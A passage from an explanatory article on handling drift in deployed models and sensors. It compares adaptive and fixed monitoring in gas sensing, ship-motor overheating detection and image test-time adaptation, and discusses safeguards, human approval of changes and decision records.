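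The classifier got much worse as the sensors drifted. Self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident predictions, did worse than no adaptation, even when the model learned only from predictions with at least 99% confidence. It probably reinforced its own mistakes. Two methods that aligned the new data with the old did better, but Zheng and Paiva chose the methods' settings using labels that a real operator wouldn't have.

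The simplest method subtracted each batch's average from its readings. It kept accuracy at 70 to 75% until the sixth batch, about 18 months in, and then failed badly. It also assumes that only the sensors have changed, not the gases. If a factory started releasing more ammonia, subtracting the average would remove part of the real increase.

More recent work has not solved these problems. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) finds that several existing methods fail after a slight change to the usual test, and proposes training on early drift and testing on later, more severe drift. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) still lists uncertain labels and accumulated errors as weaknesses of methods that adapt the classifier.

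### The case for continuous adaptation

A model that never adapts can also be dangerous. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2025) describes a monitor for overheating in ships' motors. It predicts each motor's temperature from its power, speed and cooling, and raises an alarm when the measured temperature stays too far above the prediction. On several ships, maintenance changed the cooling, and the motors began to run cooler than predicted, by about 7 °C in one example. A motor could then overheat by several degrees without raising an alarm, because it would still be below the predicted temperature.

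Overheating and better cooling are both real changes, but only overheating is an emergency. Tveten and Stakkeland distinguish them by duration, assuming that overheating develops within hours and treating a change as lasting only if it continues for more than a day. Their monitor adds a single correction to the difference between measured and predicted temperature, without changing the rest of the model. The correction uses only older data, with a delay meant to be longer than any overheating event, so that the monitor doesn't adapt to one in progress.

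The researchers tested this on 162 years of combined data from 45 motors, with simulated overheating. The cooler motors in the table come from real maintenance changes, which the researchers reversed to simulate hotter motors.

| After the change | Method | False alarms | Overheating missed | Median warning before failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motors run cooler | No adaptation | 4 | 6.9% | 48 minutes |
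| Motors run cooler | Continuous adaptation | 4 | 3.0% | 56 minutes |
| Motors run cooler | Fixed limit of 130 °C | 0 | 0% | 15 minutes |
| Motors run hotter | No adaptation | 189 | 6.4% | 49 minutes |
| Motors run hotter | Continuous adaptation | 4 | 10.5% | 42 minutes |
| Motors run hotter | Fixed limit of 130 °C | 1 | 0% | 15 minutes |

Adaptation more than halved the missed events when the motors ran cooler. When they ran hotter, it removed nearly all the false alarms but missed more overheating. The fixed limit missed nothing but gave much less warning, so using it alongside adaptation makes sense, as Tveten and Stakkeland suggest.

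The monitor would still adapt to a lasting measurement fault. If a temperature sensor began to read 7 °C low, the monitor would adjust to the lower readings as it would if cooling had improved. The fixed limit would not fully protect the motor either, because the sensor would show 130 °C only when the true temperature was 137 °C.

Adaptation can also help when the fault is in the recording process. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself to new inputs as they arrive, usually without labels. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested this on photographs with artificial corruption that changed gradually over long sequences. The table gives the accuracy of one image model with ETA, a common adaptation method.

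| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
| ETA | 45.1% | 33.7% | 1.2% |
| ETA with a full reset at fixed intervals | 60.0% | 50.5% | 23.3% |
| ETA with the researchers' selective resets | 60.6% | 51.6% | 24.5% |

Without resets, ETA did worse than no adaptation at every level. Its errors built up until it assigned nearly every picture to a few categories. Three other methods, also without resets, did better than the original model at the easy and medium levels but worse at the hard level, one of them only slightly. Returning ETA to the original parameters from time to time made it do better than no adaptation. The selective method resets only part of the model, when its predictions become unusually concentrated, and includes other measures to preserve useful learning.

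Adapting to a damaged camera can therefore be a reasonable stopgap, but once someone replaces the camera, the operator should restore the original model.

### Safeguards

Operators who allow automatic adaptation can keep a frozen copy of the original model running beside the adapted one. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) show why this helps in *The Premise Is the Problem*. They added an adapter to three frozen forecasting models and simulated a sustained change. A detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the frozen models' errors, but in none when it monitored the adapter's errors.

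Comparison with the frozen copy also shows whether adaptation helps. When given only feedback that a live system could receive, the adapter forecast worse than the frozen models in 29 of 30 comparisons. Another method did better than the frozen models on all 12 dataset-and-model pairs outside the weather data, so the first result doesn't show that adaptation fails in general.

The response to an alarm also needs testing. The adapter's own monitor used a conformal test martingale, the kind of running bet described earlier. It raised false alarms in every run on clean data, partly because successive 96-step forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, which breaks the assumption behind the false-alarm guarantee. Each alarm reset the adapter's estimate of its own uncertainty and triggered other changes that made it learn faster. With immediate feedback, the adapter's errors grew out of control in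 60 of 450 runs, compared with 1 of 450 when the researchers removed only that reset. The reset made the adapter more responsive to whatever data came next, unlike the resets that Lim and colleagues used, which restored earlier parameters.

When outcomes are missing, operators can still compare an adapted model's performance with the original model's. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) estimates the adapted model's error from its uncertainty, and raises an alarm when a cautious estimate of that error exceeds the original model's error on old data by more than a set tolerance. In tests, the alarm sounded within 25 steps under severe image noise and stayed silent on unchanged images. It also detected a deliberately collapsed model. However, nobody can confirm without labels that uncertainty is still a good guide to error. Operators can use the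 alarm to decide when to take a model offline, but not to choose between retraining it and cleaning the camera lens.

Limiting how fast a monitor adapts gives only partial protection. A slower monitor gives a longer warning after a sudden fault, but it also gives more false alarms after a legitimate change, and a slow enough fault stays within any speed limit. It helps to limit the total correction as well. If software at the cold store can correct T1 by at most 1 °C, a fault that grows by 0.01 °C a day will reach the limit after 100 days, and a person will have to investigate.

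Another safeguard is to filter suspicious data out of training. *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (2026) tests this with radio receivers that learn the normal background signal while an unauthorized transmitter is active. The filter kept the transmitter out of the background model and kept the alarm on, but the model then needed about 306 samples to catch up with real changes in the background. Letting the model follow the estimated trend cut this to about 50 samples, but also made it vulnerable to a transmitter that gradually grew stronger. In a test with such a transmitter, every model learned its signal as normal.

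Written records can help software choose a correction. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives a language model an industrial plant's shift logs, maintenance records and signs of drift in the data. The language model estimates whether an error is more likely to come from a biased measurement or from a change such as a different load. Software combines this estimate with later measurements and applies a limited correction to the output of a frozen specialist model. It reduces or drops the correction if the evidence is weak or contradictory. The method reduced the average error by more than 20% in major test conditions on a mineral-processing plant and a simulated penicillin process. It depends on usable records, which a plant may not have for a fault that nobody noticed.

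An operator can also adapt the monitor and leave the model alone, as WATCH does after a mild shift in the population.

### Who decides, and on what record

Many organizations have not settled who makes these choices. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held the workshops in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

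Other participants described a shortage of reliable labels, uncertainty about what counts as normal performance, and a need for thresholds that trigger a review. They also had trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many machines. Some said monitoring cost too much or they couldn't find qualified staff. Privacy rules can prevent companies from sharing activity logs that would help with diagnosis. The publication focuses on generative AI, and because it collects opinions, it doesn't show how common each problem is. NIST's web summary, *New Report*, lists how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question.

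Software can reasonably take steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing retraining or switching to a backup sensor. A named person should approve a new reference period or the permanent replacement of a model, because those steps can make a fault look normal from then on. That person needs access to the pipeline team's logs and to reports from the people who use the predictions, since usually no single team sees both.

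The decision also needs a record that someone else can check. For the streaming company's failed join, it might contain the following.

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| What changed | Recorded zeros rose overnight from 10% to 55% |
| Odds before the check | 75% for a failed join, from the last 20 similar drops |
| New evidence | Half of all joins are failing, and 8 of 10 users telephoned had been listening |
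| Action | The pipeline lead pauses retraining, keeps the previous model and repairs the join |
| Affected data | Engineers flag activity since that night as unreliable and keep the raw events |
| Reason to reconsider | Zeros stay above 20% after the join works again |

Engineers who flag the data instead of deleting them can correct them later, as NASA's team did with its ozone readings. The last entry should name a result that the chosen explanation predicts. A general performance score is a poor choice because a correct repair can lower it, as refreshing the stale activity data did in the music-service example.
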